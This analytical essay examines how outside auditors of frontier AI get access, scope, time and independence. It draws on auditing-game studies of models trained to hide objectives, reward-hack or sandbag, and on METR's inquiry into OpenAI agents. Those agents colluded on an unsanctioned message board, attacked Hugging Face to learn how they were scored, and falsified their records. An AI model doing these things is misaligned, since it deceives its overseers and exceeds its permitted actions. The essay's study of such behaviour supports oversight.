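Auditors often don't know what kind of fault they are looking for. In 2024, Casper and colleagues made the best-known case for giving them inside, or white-box, access. They pointed out that querying a model can prove that it has a fault but not that it has none. An auditor with white-box access can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use this to find inputs that make the model fail. Researchers who did this with open models found attacks that also worked on closed ones, including GPT-4. Auditors can also train a model further on a few harmful examples, which often undoes its safety training and reveals what it could still do if someone misused it.

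"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" argues that auditors should also see the training data and the developer's documents. Researchers who examined widely used public datasets found hateful material and child-abuse content that others had overlooked. The documents can show auditors which tests the company has already run, so they can concentrate on the rest.

One of their examples is less convincing. It concerns an auditor checking whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. If nothing in the model's internal activations distinguishes a conservative user from a liberal one, that is stronger evidence against pandering than any number of sample conversations. But a capable model will probably register the user's politics whether or not it acts on them, so it would rarely pass this test even if it didn't pander.

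In 2025 Marks and colleagues tested the argument for access with an exercise known as an auditing game. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and conceal it, then asked four teams, who were not told what to look for, to find out what was wrong. The objective was reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a model is scored during training. Three teams found it, but the fourth, the only team limited to querying the model, did not.

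People often cite the game as proof that auditors need white-box access, but it doesn't show which kind they need. The successful auditors had both the weights and the training data, and searching the data may have been more useful than having the weights. Only one team was restricted to queries, and it could also have failed because of bad luck or a poor choice of method.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger version with an AI agent as the auditor. They made 56 variants of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two ways of teaching each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess. The agent investigated each variant 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation counted as a success if any of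 the agent's ten final guesses was right.

The agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The three best tools, all black-box, raised this to 52–58%. The most successful made the model continue raw text outside the usual chat format. Another made it write the user's next message, and the third forced it to start its reply with words the auditor had chosen. For all three tools, a second AI model wrote a wide range of prompts for the agent.

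White-box tools helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40% to 47% on the variants that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost 4 points on variants with stronger training against confession. One tool that steered the model's activations towards honesty made it admit to faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them.

Much of the difficulty was in using the evidence. One variant cheated on programming tasks by writing code that produced the expected test results without solving the problem. A white-box tool detected signs of programming problems inside the model, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding and missed the cheating. The agent had the same trouble with black-box tools until Sheshadri and colleagues gave it more help. When raw text was optional, the agent never used it in two-thirds of runs. A better auditor might get more out of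 both kinds of tool.

This doesn't prove that chat access is enough for an audit. The three successful tools need control over exactly how text enters the model, which developers can withhold from ordinary customers. The agent also lacked the training data that successful auditors had in 2025. Each variant learned one narrow behaviour, which may make it easier to audit than a model whose faults emerged gradually during training.

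White-box access also seems to matter for detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities. An auditor who sees only a poor score can't easily tell whether the model lacks the ability or is hiding it. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another 2025 auditing game, by Taylor and colleagues, in which black-box access was not enough to identify the sandbagging models.

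Together, these experiments support giving auditors more than chat access when they are looking for concealment. The experiments don't yet show that access to the weights is more useful than access to the training data or better control over the model's inputs.

### Access without handing over the model

A developer has roughly three ways to let an auditor look inside a model without giving away a copy, and each has a drawback for the auditor.

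The developer can invite the auditor to work on its premises, using its machines. Casper and colleagues compare this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to nuclear sites. On-site auditors can use almost any method, but they have to travel, and a small organisation may struggle to spare its best people for weeks. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists further precautions from other industries, including escorts, background checks, accounts that expire and logs of every file an auditor opens. The logs help trace leaks, but they also show the developer what the auditor is interested in.

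Remote access avoids the travel. The auditor sends an analysis to the developer's servers to run on the real model, and receives the results but never the weights. In one version, the auditor first builds the tests on a mock model and mock data. This works well if the auditor knows what to run, but badly if they want to explore. Some results also reveal information about the model itself. Word probabilities, for example, can reveal its size and parts of its design. A developer will therefore want to refuse some requests, and Casper and colleagues suggest a process for settling those disputes.

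Secure enclaves, which are sealed computing environments, can protect both sides' material during a test. According to Charnock and colleagues, however, every party still has to be online at the same time, and such privacy tools need to become more efficient before companies can rely on them for very large computations.

Auditors have secrets to protect too, chiefly their test questions, which they have to replace once a developer has seen them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that both current practice and existing proposals neglect the auditor's privacy. Running an audit entirely on the developer's machines protects the model but exposes the test questions to the developer.

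The third method is to match access to the stakes. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels:

- Level 1 is black-box access, but to more than the public product. Auditors can test versions without safety training, switch off the filters and read the model's written reasoning.
- Level 2 adds word probabilities and the ability to train the model further on the auditor's own data.
- Level 3 adds the model's internal values, a detailed account of its training data and the company's full internal test reports.

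They suggest level 1 for minor updates and level 3 for models far more capable than their predecessors. In January 2026 they considered level 2 clearly feasible and knew of no outside white-box trial on a closed model. OpenAI has since given outsiders access to some training data and source code through its embedded assessments.

The weakness of staged access is that someone has to judge a model's risk before the audit meant to assess it. If the developer makes that judgement, it can choose a low level of access for a model that needs a high one.

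Time limits can also make access worthless. The EU's code of practice treats 20 working days as appropriate for most outside evaluations, but evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about a week in 2025. Charnock and colleagues say that auditors with three weeks or less usually find only obvious faults, because they can't design new tests or repeat the ones that failed. An auditor with so little time may not benefit much from hundreds of pages of internal documents.

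Auditors can get some inside information without the developer's help. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) points out that a business using someone else's model often holds the logs of its use, the standing instructions it gave the model and a record of the actions the model took. A hospital or employer could show these to an auditor unless its contract forbade it. These records can show how staff used the model and what happened, which a test from outside can't, though they won't explain how the model works.

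### Which objections this evidence supports

Google's preference for testing inputs and outputs is sound when an audit measures error rates or differences between groups. An auditor doesn't need a model's weights to measure a fairness gap, so a developer can reasonably refuse to provide them. More queries, a stable version of the model and labelled data would be more useful to the auditor.

The same preference is much harder to justify when the auditor suspects deception. If a developer swaps its answers, the outputs may still look plausible, so an auditor given only those outputs has to trust the evidence that the audit is meant to check.

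The trade-secret objection also loses some force. In the lie-detection task, most of the benefit came from a single hidden layer, which an auditor could analyse on the developer's servers without taking a copy. Some risk of a leak remains, which is a reason to restrict what auditors can take away but a weak reason to refuse them access.

Developers can reasonably object to auditors who want full access by default. More access sometimes made the lie detectors worse on unfamiliar lies, and white-box tools sometimes distracted the agent in AuditBench. But these results depend on today's methods, and auditors can't improve methods for closed models if they never get to try them on those models.

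The experiments tested only models. An auditor still needs records and interviews to judge the developer's own conduct, and the developer usually decides which to provide.

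## How unequal knowledge shapes the terms of an audit

When a developer agrees to an audit, the contract determines which records the auditor can read and which employees it can interview. The developer has a fair idea of where its problems are, but the auditor has to request records and interviews without knowing which ones matter. The developer can therefore share most of its records and, without lying, withhold the few that would hurt it.

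An auditor offered bad terms can refuse the job, publish the limits along with the findings, or ask for a substitute. Refusing the job usually leaves the public with only the developer's account. Publishing the limits helps readers because a developer's refusal is evidence of a problem, though often weak. Suppose one company in ten has a serious fault in how it monitors its AI agents. Companies with the fault refuse to open their monitoring records 60% of the time, and the others refuse 20% of the time to protect trade secrets. Of 1,000 companies, 60 with the fault and 180 without it will refuse. A company that refuses therefore has a 25% chance of having the fault, compared with 10% for companies overall.

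The auditor could instead offer to read the records on the company's premises and take nothing away. If only 5% of the sound companies still refuse, the refusals come from 45 sound companies and the same 60 faulty ones, so a company that refuses now has a 57% chance of being faulty. The numbers are invented, but they show why an auditor should offer a substitute even if it expects the developer to say no.

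### METR's inquiry at OpenAI

The inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face shows in unusual detail how such a bargain works. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out their terms as well as their findings. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted computing credits that it valued at about $400,000.

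The three found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, mostly to learn how their test was scored. The agents knew the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. A search found between three and six agents that thought of warning a human, but none did. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, which record each agent's actions and written reasoning, contained entries that the agents had falsified in small trials.

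These findings don't flatter OpenAI, so the terms clearly allowed METR to publish unwelcome results. But OpenAI had disclosed the message board itself three weeks before METR published.

### The questions and the model

On 29 July, OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions covering which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test they were taking contributed to their behaviour. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI asked the auditors to examine only 7 to 13 July. METR gives the agreed period as 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the data it saw came from 7 July or later.

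OpenAI justified these dates by saying that a model first gained administrator access to an internal system on 26 June and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face came on 13 July. Hugging Face's own account supports the second date. But on 5 August, a week after OpenAI and METR had settled the questions, OpenAI told a security conference that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May and had continued to compromise its systems after 13 July. Both fell outside METR's scope. METR doesn't say whether it knew about them when it agreed to the dates, but OpenAI was in a much better position to know what the dates would leave out.

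OpenAI also asked for the question about the test, which was a fair question with a useful answer. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be broken into in the intended way, and METR concluded that impossible tasks push agents to look for ways to cheat. But this answer draws attention to the test, while the contract excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether the incident fitted a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked.

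METR's one good defence against a narrow scope was a list of questions that an inquiry into such an incident should ask, which it had published the day before the agreement. Six of the seven agreed questions closely match that list, and METR names the omitted ones in its report. If an auditor publishes its preferred questions before bargaining, readers can much more easily see what it gave up.

A developer also knows which versions of a model exist and how they differ. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that METR could not query. OpenAI said it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access" after the incident, so its own researchers couldn't use it either. The precaution was sensible, but it prevented METR from rerunning the same situation with one instruction changed to see whether the model attacked again.

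METR received transcripts and computing power instead, the kind of trade that Goyal and colleagues suggest. These worked well for questions about what the agents had done, but they couldn't show what the agents would have done under different instructions, and reading more transcripts wouldn't have changed that.

An auditor who queries a model may see slightly better behaviour than other users do. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko describes an experiment in which Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. The differences were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company. Transcripts of past runs avoid this problem because no auditor took part in them. But Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, points out that sampling past interactions doesn't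 help anyone anticipate new problems.

### Data and time

OpenAI chose the transcripts for METR's first two visits by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. A search like this finds misconduct a company already knows how to look for. METR did not learn how OpenAI had selected the transcripts until its second visit.

METR then tested how complete the selection was. An agent must have written each message on the board, so METR drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and METR could trace only three of those. Because the sample was so small, the true share of traceable attack messages could have been anywhere between about 4% and 48%. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and concluded that METR had roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

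| Visit | Transcripts | Entries from the message board | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later 285 | 150,000, later 1.2 million | None yet |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | Roughly 30% of activity related to the attack |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | Just over 90% of activity on the board |

For the last visit, OpenAI used a simple search similar to one METR had proposed. In a new sample of 100 messages, METR traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and nearly all the others to a particular agent.

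The extra data and time changed the findings. METR discovered only on the last visit that agents had succeeded in falsifying their records, so a report written after the second visit would have left out one of METR's most worrying results.

Limited time also favours the developer, which already knows where to look. OpenAI originally offered METR two days, and the full record of the message board arrived late on the second. Even on its last visit, METR ran twelve automated searches of the transcripts but had too little time to work through the results of three, including one for agents that evaded security checks.

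METR got more time mainly by writing down what it couldn't conclude. On 3 August it sent OpenAI a proposal for much broader data, but offered to go ahead without it if the report could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted, saying the full data would take much longer to put together. In its next draft, METR warned that it might be missing important events. OpenAI then ran its own check of the coverage, collected a fuller set and invited the auditors back. A company that wants to cite an outside report has a reason to resolve the caveats in it, and METR seems to have achieved more by being allowed to state them than by its original request. This would work less well with a company that didn't care how the report looked.

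### Supervision and contact with staff

METR couldn't search OpenAI's stored data itself and had to request each dataset, so OpenAI could see what interested the auditors. The auditors also wrote part of their first draft on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI forwarded it to their own accounts the next morning. METR reports no interference, but such an arrangement lets a developer prepare its answers during the audit.

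Developers would like to supervise embedded evaluators more closely. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI feared evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. A person familiar with the talks said the measures under discussion included having employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

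The fear of leaks has some basis. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. In one, attackers stole a key to AI models, though only public ones. But an observer in the room does little to prevent that kind of theft, and employees will probably be less frank about a manager's decision if a colleague is listening. Logs of the files an evaluator opens would protect secrets without affecting interviews.

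Banning evaluators from working at two companies could also make skilled evaluators scarcer. METR now has people at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the ban would have to apply to individuals rather than organisations.

Auditors need interviews because they can rarely understand a company's records without help. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents and nobody to ask gets no further than an auditor with nothing. METR interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, partly to find out how the company had put the datasets together. For example, METR first thought a label on the message board meant a phase of a project, and learned on its last visit that the label was an agent's name.

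A public dispute over contact between OpenAI's staff and METR began in October. The Associated Press (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reported that the company had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with it. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

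Outsiders can't judge who is right without seeing what the researchers sent and what the policies allowed. A company may well have to discipline someone who shares secrets carelessly, even with a trusted auditor. But whichever account is correct, the dismissals could make later audits harder, because employees who aren't sure what they may tell an auditor will say less. An audit contract could reduce this risk by listing the subjects employees may discuss freely and protecting those who keep to the list.

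### Redaction

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except a general description of the audit's scope and terms. That exception helped readers, because a developer that can hide the terms can make a narrow audit look broad. METR also stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise.

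Some of the redactions were small. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only 30 of these quotes in the public version, so METR paraphrased others and marked them as paraphrases. Readers lose some of the agents' exact wording but can still follow the argument.

OpenAI also removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. This matters more because the contract already excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training. Readers therefore know what the model did but very little about why it was so much more involved than GPT-5.6 Sol, the publicly available model that ran the other 5% or so of the agents. OpenAI may have had good commercial reasons for the redaction. A person familiar with past dealings with the companies told Reuters that information the companies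 consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what a reader needs to judge a model's risk.

Beyond redactions, METR edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI. It admits that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. METR stands by its substantive conclusions, but readers can't tell how much milder the published version is than the drafts.

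In the discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the web forum LessWrong, one reader praised the auditors but argued that nobody should call the report independent, since OpenAI could redact it and decides whether METR gets access next time. Another reader agreed that the limits were surprising but noted that OpenAI had let the auditors return twice when their first access proved insufficient. Both points are fair. The report contains a lot that readers could not have learned elsewhere, but the omission of a subject is poor evidence that nothing was wrong.

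### The right to publish

Auditors have often accepted tighter terms than these. After the three-week test of Anthropic's monitoring in March 2026, Anthropic received the 26-page report, and only some of METR's own staff received a copy, with redactions (METR, 2026). METR published more detailed findings that May. For a wider study that year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models. In an explanation reproduced in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR says it wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence it published. Under this rule, an auditor can reach an alarming conclusion but may be unable to publish the evidence needed to convince others.

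In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators more freedom. Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI promised "editorial independence". Both promises were qualified. Krywko reports that Anthropic reserved the right to redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, though it could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) says that OpenAI also mentioned the need to protect confidential information in its document, dated 22 September.

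Reuters then reported in October, citing two anonymous sources who knew about the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they worried that the findings could reveal trade secrets. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, adds that the sources said the companies still wanted strict control on 5 October, but that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

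Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before control their own methods, findings and publications. Firms that are new to its models need its review and approval before they publish, until they know the systems better. OpenAI denied wanting sign-off on entire reports. Its usual practice, according to the company, is to take out confidential details, and evaluators are free to tell readers if the cuts are large.

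OpenAI's reply matches what happened with METR in August. It is also consistent with the Reuters account, because a company that decides which details are confidential can control much of a report without approving all of it. Anthropic's reply is partly reasonable, since a newcomer is more likely to misread a complicated system. But a newcomer also has less of a reputation to lose and less power to walk away, so Anthropic would have the most control over the evaluators least able to resist it. A right to comment before publication, with the evaluator free to reject the comments, would catch the same mistakes.

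Under the arrangements that the companies announced that autumn after the talks, METR will publish its risk assessments of Anthropic, but Transluce can't publish results about OpenAI's internal models. METR therefore seems to have got better terms from Anthropic than newcomers could expect.

Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redactions will be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Amodei's ban on removing findings merely because they are unfavourable would be stronger if someone outside the company decided which findings were proprietary. Many damaging findings could qualify as proprietary because they describe how the company trains or monitors its models.

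### When the two sides disagree

OpenAI and METR's main factual disagreement was about how much of the activity the transcripts covered. They settled it by repeating the same test on a larger sample. This was easier because both had the data and accepted the method, but no test of this kind can settle whether a risk is acceptable.

In such cases the auditor's best protection is the right to publish its disagreement. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but said publicly that several of the claims supporting this conclusion were weak without more analysis and experiments.

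A developer that sees criticism coming can revise its own report so that the criticism looks misplaced. When Anthropic revised its sabotage report before METR had finished its review, METR (2026) addressed this problem by publishing reviews of both versions, with an appendix on the differences. It also promised another review if the public version contained changes that affected its opinion. METR (2026) did the same for Anthropic's report on the risks of AI that automates AI research. Readers can compare the reviews to see which criticisms a revision dealt with.

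The order of events favoured OpenAI, which read METR's drafts and used the findings in its own report, published the same day as METR's. METR did not see OpenAI's report beforehand, and checking its claims was outside METR's scope. A contract could give the auditor the same right as the developer to read and comment on the other's report before publication.

### What auditors can't check for themselves

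Better audit terms won't help an auditor who doesn't understand the developer's answers. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs someone who knows each role on the development team, because it can't audit a role that none of its members knows. Few organisations could meet that standard when auditing a frontier developer. It also seems too strict for a narrow audit, since a team can count errors without a chip designer. It makes more sense for an audit of the whole company, where any gap in the team's knowledge would leave part of the company unaudited.

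METR's team of three tried to make up for its size by having copies of GPT-5.6 Sol read most of the transcripts and write well over a thousand pages of analysis. One copy missed a large amount of data when drawing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. METR also found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with an innocent-looking description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive.

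GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but wasn't confident it would have caught them. LessWrong readers asked whether the auditors could have used another company's model, which would have been a sensible check on at least a sample of the transcripts. METR says it could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI, so a larger team or a longer visit would also have reduced its reliance on GPT-5.6 Sol.

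Other kinds of dependence are harder to avoid, because only the developer holds the relevant records. METR marks the statements in its report that came from OpenAI, and it could check some of them more thoroughly than others.

| What OpenAI told METR | What METR had to check it against |
|---|---|
| The last meaningful attack on Hugging Face came on 13 July | The transcripts and Hugging Face's own account, which both agreed |
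| The transcripts were unredacted | The transcripts themselves, which showed no sign of redaction |
| The main message board held at least 95% of the agents' unsanctioned communication through one internal system | Its own understanding, which was consistent with this, but no careful investigation |
| Nothing critical happened between 26 June and 6 July that METR was missing | One transcript, because OpenAI said it had wiped the earlier message board on 6 July |
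| The main model was not intended for release | Nothing that METR describes |

The best check came from Hugging Face, which had its own records and no reason to protect OpenAI. Many incidents have no such outside witness, and an inquiry into a model's training will almost never have one. An auditor can still ask to draw its own random samples, put the same question to several employees separately, and compare their answers with records made before anyone expected an audit.

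Reviews of written reports depend on the developer even more. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* relied on a draft of an internal review and on Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark where non-public evidence had influenced its conclusions, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement of evidence that Anthropic supplied.

Expertise helps an auditor decide which explanations to accept. When OpenAI said in early August that the broader data would take much longer to assemble, METR had little basis to dispute this. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI provided a narrower set than METR had first requested, but one that was nearly complete for the agreed period. OpenAI's statement may have been accurate, since the original request was larger. An auditor who knew the company's logging systems could have proposed the simpler search at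 the start.

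## Whether an auditor the developer chooses and pays can be independent

An auditor with plenty of access, time and expertise can still go easy on the company that hired it. It may lose its next contract if its report is critical, and a reputation for leniency may win it new ones. If these incentives strongly affect what auditors report, audits that developers agree to will fail even when developers open all their records. Who pays the auditor matters much less if good rules can limit the effect of these incentives.

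The best evidence comes from Indian factories, where researchers could compare the auditors' reports with what actually came out of the chimneys and drains.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to commission an environmental audit every year. The factory picks and pays the auditor, who sends pollution readings to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They randomly assigned half of 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, mostly textile plants, to a new four-part set of rules for two years.

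1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. The auditor's fee came from a central pool. It was a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work. Factories under the old rules reported paying about 24,000 rupees, less than a proper audit usually cost, which suggests that some auditors never took all the readings.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
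4. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks at factories under the old rules, where auditors didn't expect them. The table compares the auditors' reports with the checks for both groups.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
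| Readings within the legal limit, according to the checks | 56% | 62% |
| Soot and dust readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Soot and dust readings just under the limit, according to the checks | 19% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported about 29% of all readings as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were only slightly below the limit, where they would presumably attract less attention than much lower ones. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

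Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more violations at factories they had been assigned than at factories that had hired them. The improvement therefore didn't come just from attracting more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, factories under the new rules also polluted less than those under the old ones, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. All of it seems to have come from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose.

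The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. Factories that exceeded a limit by less than half faced closure or disconnection from utilities in under 10% of cases, but those at more than ten times the limit faced these penalties in over 70%. More honest audits changed factories' behavior when the regulator was likely to punish them.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. They doubt that higher fees alone would have done much, because an auditor nobody checks can keep the extra money. They also warn that the effect might fade after two years, for example if the people doing the checks began colluding with the auditors.

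### What carries over to AI

The same conflict of interest applies to AI evaluations, because a developer that chooses and pays its evaluator can choose a different one next time. Duflo and colleagues believe the problem exists in every third-party audit market. In all the markets they knew of, the audited company hired the auditor directly.

They also cite research on credit ratings, which resemble AI safety audits more closely because they are judgements made by large firms with reputations to protect. The research compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake.

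The remedy is harder to apply to AI audits because it relied on repeat measurements, which work well for pollution. If an auditor falsifies its reports on ten factories and each report has a one-in-five chance of being checked, the chance that at least one is checked is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A second team could check an AI audit in the same way if the audit counts errors and the developer keeps a copy of the model version that was tested.

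A safety audit is often a search for an unknown fault, and an honest auditor can miss it. In the AuditBench experiments, even the best tools uncovered a model's hidden behaviour in only a little over half of the runs. If two honest auditors each have a 50% chance of finding a fault, one will find it and the other will miss it half the time. If a second auditor finds a fault that the first missed, that is therefore weak evidence that the first was lenient. The researchers in Gujarat could average many readings from each auditor, so luck mattered less. Audits of whole companies can't be averaged in the same way because there are too few frontier developers.

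There are also too few AI auditors. Only a handful of organisations can examine a frontier developer in depth, so even a random assignment would be fairly predictable. In the experiment's first year, by contrast, 42 audit firms were working at the factories, and more firms wanted to join the new scheme than it could use. An auditor assigned to an AI developer would also need time to learn how the company works, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for complicated clients.

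Long assignments could also make auditors less impartial. Earlier research, which Duflo and colleagues cite, suggests that auditors who become deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. The Gujarat results are somewhat reassuring, because the same firms became more truthful when their incentives changed. But those auditors spent about three days a year at each factory, while embedded evaluators may spend months beside a developer's staff.

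The law also required Gujarat's factories to have an audit to stay open. Without a similar law, an AI evaluator depends on the developer for access even if someone else pays, so it still has a reason to want to be invited back.

### Accenture's contract with Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 18 September 2026, within days of Amodei's promise to bring evaluators in, that it had chosen the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. It will evaluate and attack models to find weaknesses, assess whether they behave as intended, and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for this kind of evaluation.

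Anthropic and Accenture already did a lot of business together. Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and a plan to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use its Claude models. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

This arrangement conflicts with the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of the same day, which rules out other significant business between an evaluator and the developer.

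Accenture is big enough to survive losing the evaluation work, unlike a small auditor that depends on each contract. But it has a different conflict of interest, because it helps other companies adopt Claude, and a finding that Claude is unsafe could embarrass it in front of those clients. Accenture therefore has an interest in the findings as well as the fee, so its work looks closer to a second-party audit than a third-party one.

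Accenture knows how businesses use AI in practice, which a research organisation may not, and Anthropic gives this as a reason for choosing it. Accenture also has less to lose from criticising Claude than a company that sells only Claude. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) notes that Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic. If Claude turned out to be unsafe, Accenture could move some clients to a rival's model. This reduces the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it.

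Anthropic says that paying an evaluator directly is not the best system. According to Stanciuc, it would prefer pooled or government funding but is paying Accenture directly because neither exists yet. The admission is unusually candid, and the lack of other funding is a fair reason not to wait. But pooled funding would solve only part of the problem, because Accenture would still earn money by helping clients use Claude.

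Whether an auditor the developer pays counts as independent depends largely on how the developer defines independence. In October Anthropic wrote that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. A consultancy with thousands of other clients could pass a test of financial dependence and still fail the open letter's test of other business. The White House accord doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor, so developers can choose the easier test.

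### What disclosure achieved at pymetrics

An earlier paid audit shows how far a careful auditor can guard against the influence of the developer's money. Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove had gone to court for the right to test hiring websites without permission. They later worked with colleagues at Northeastern University to lead an audit of pymetrics, which sold games that employers used to screen job applicants. pymetrics agreed to the audit and paid for it, and the team published it in 2021.

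The company claimed that its software tested each screening model against the four-fifths rule before an employer used it. The auditors mainly examined whether the software did this, and concluded that it did. They also disclosed the payment and the company's involvement, so readers could take both into account.

These safeguards protected the audit's answers better than they protected its choice of questions. The audit didn't test whether the games picked people who would be good at the job, which a rejected applicant might reasonably want to know.

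The Gujarat comparison also calls for caution because the law there fixed the form of the audit report and the list of pollutants, so a lenient auditor had to misreport the numbers. An AI auditor can be lenient just by accepting a narrow scope, and repeating its measurements would not reveal that.

### Other ways to pay for an audit

Changing who pays for an audit doesn't necessarily change who chooses the auditor.

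| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contract, as with Accenture | The developer | The developer |
| Donor-funded evaluator, such as METR | Donors | The developer, by granting access |
| Accredited assurance firm | The developer | The developer, from an approved list |
| Government tester | Taxpayers | The government |
| Pool or levy with assigned auditors | Developers, through a fund | Whoever runs the fund |

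#### Refusing the developer's money

METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers, although it has accepted computing credits from OpenAI. In August 2026 it reported raising commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it can afford to turn down developers' money. A developer can't threaten that income by cancelling a contract, but it can still refuse METR access next time.

Auditors can refuse a developer's money more easily than they can avoid personal ties to its people. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR says that Christiano joined after the investigation ended. That answers the charge that the investigator was examining a spouse's organisation at the time, but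 not the broader worry about how close auditors and developers are. An Anthropic employee also recently left to work at METR.

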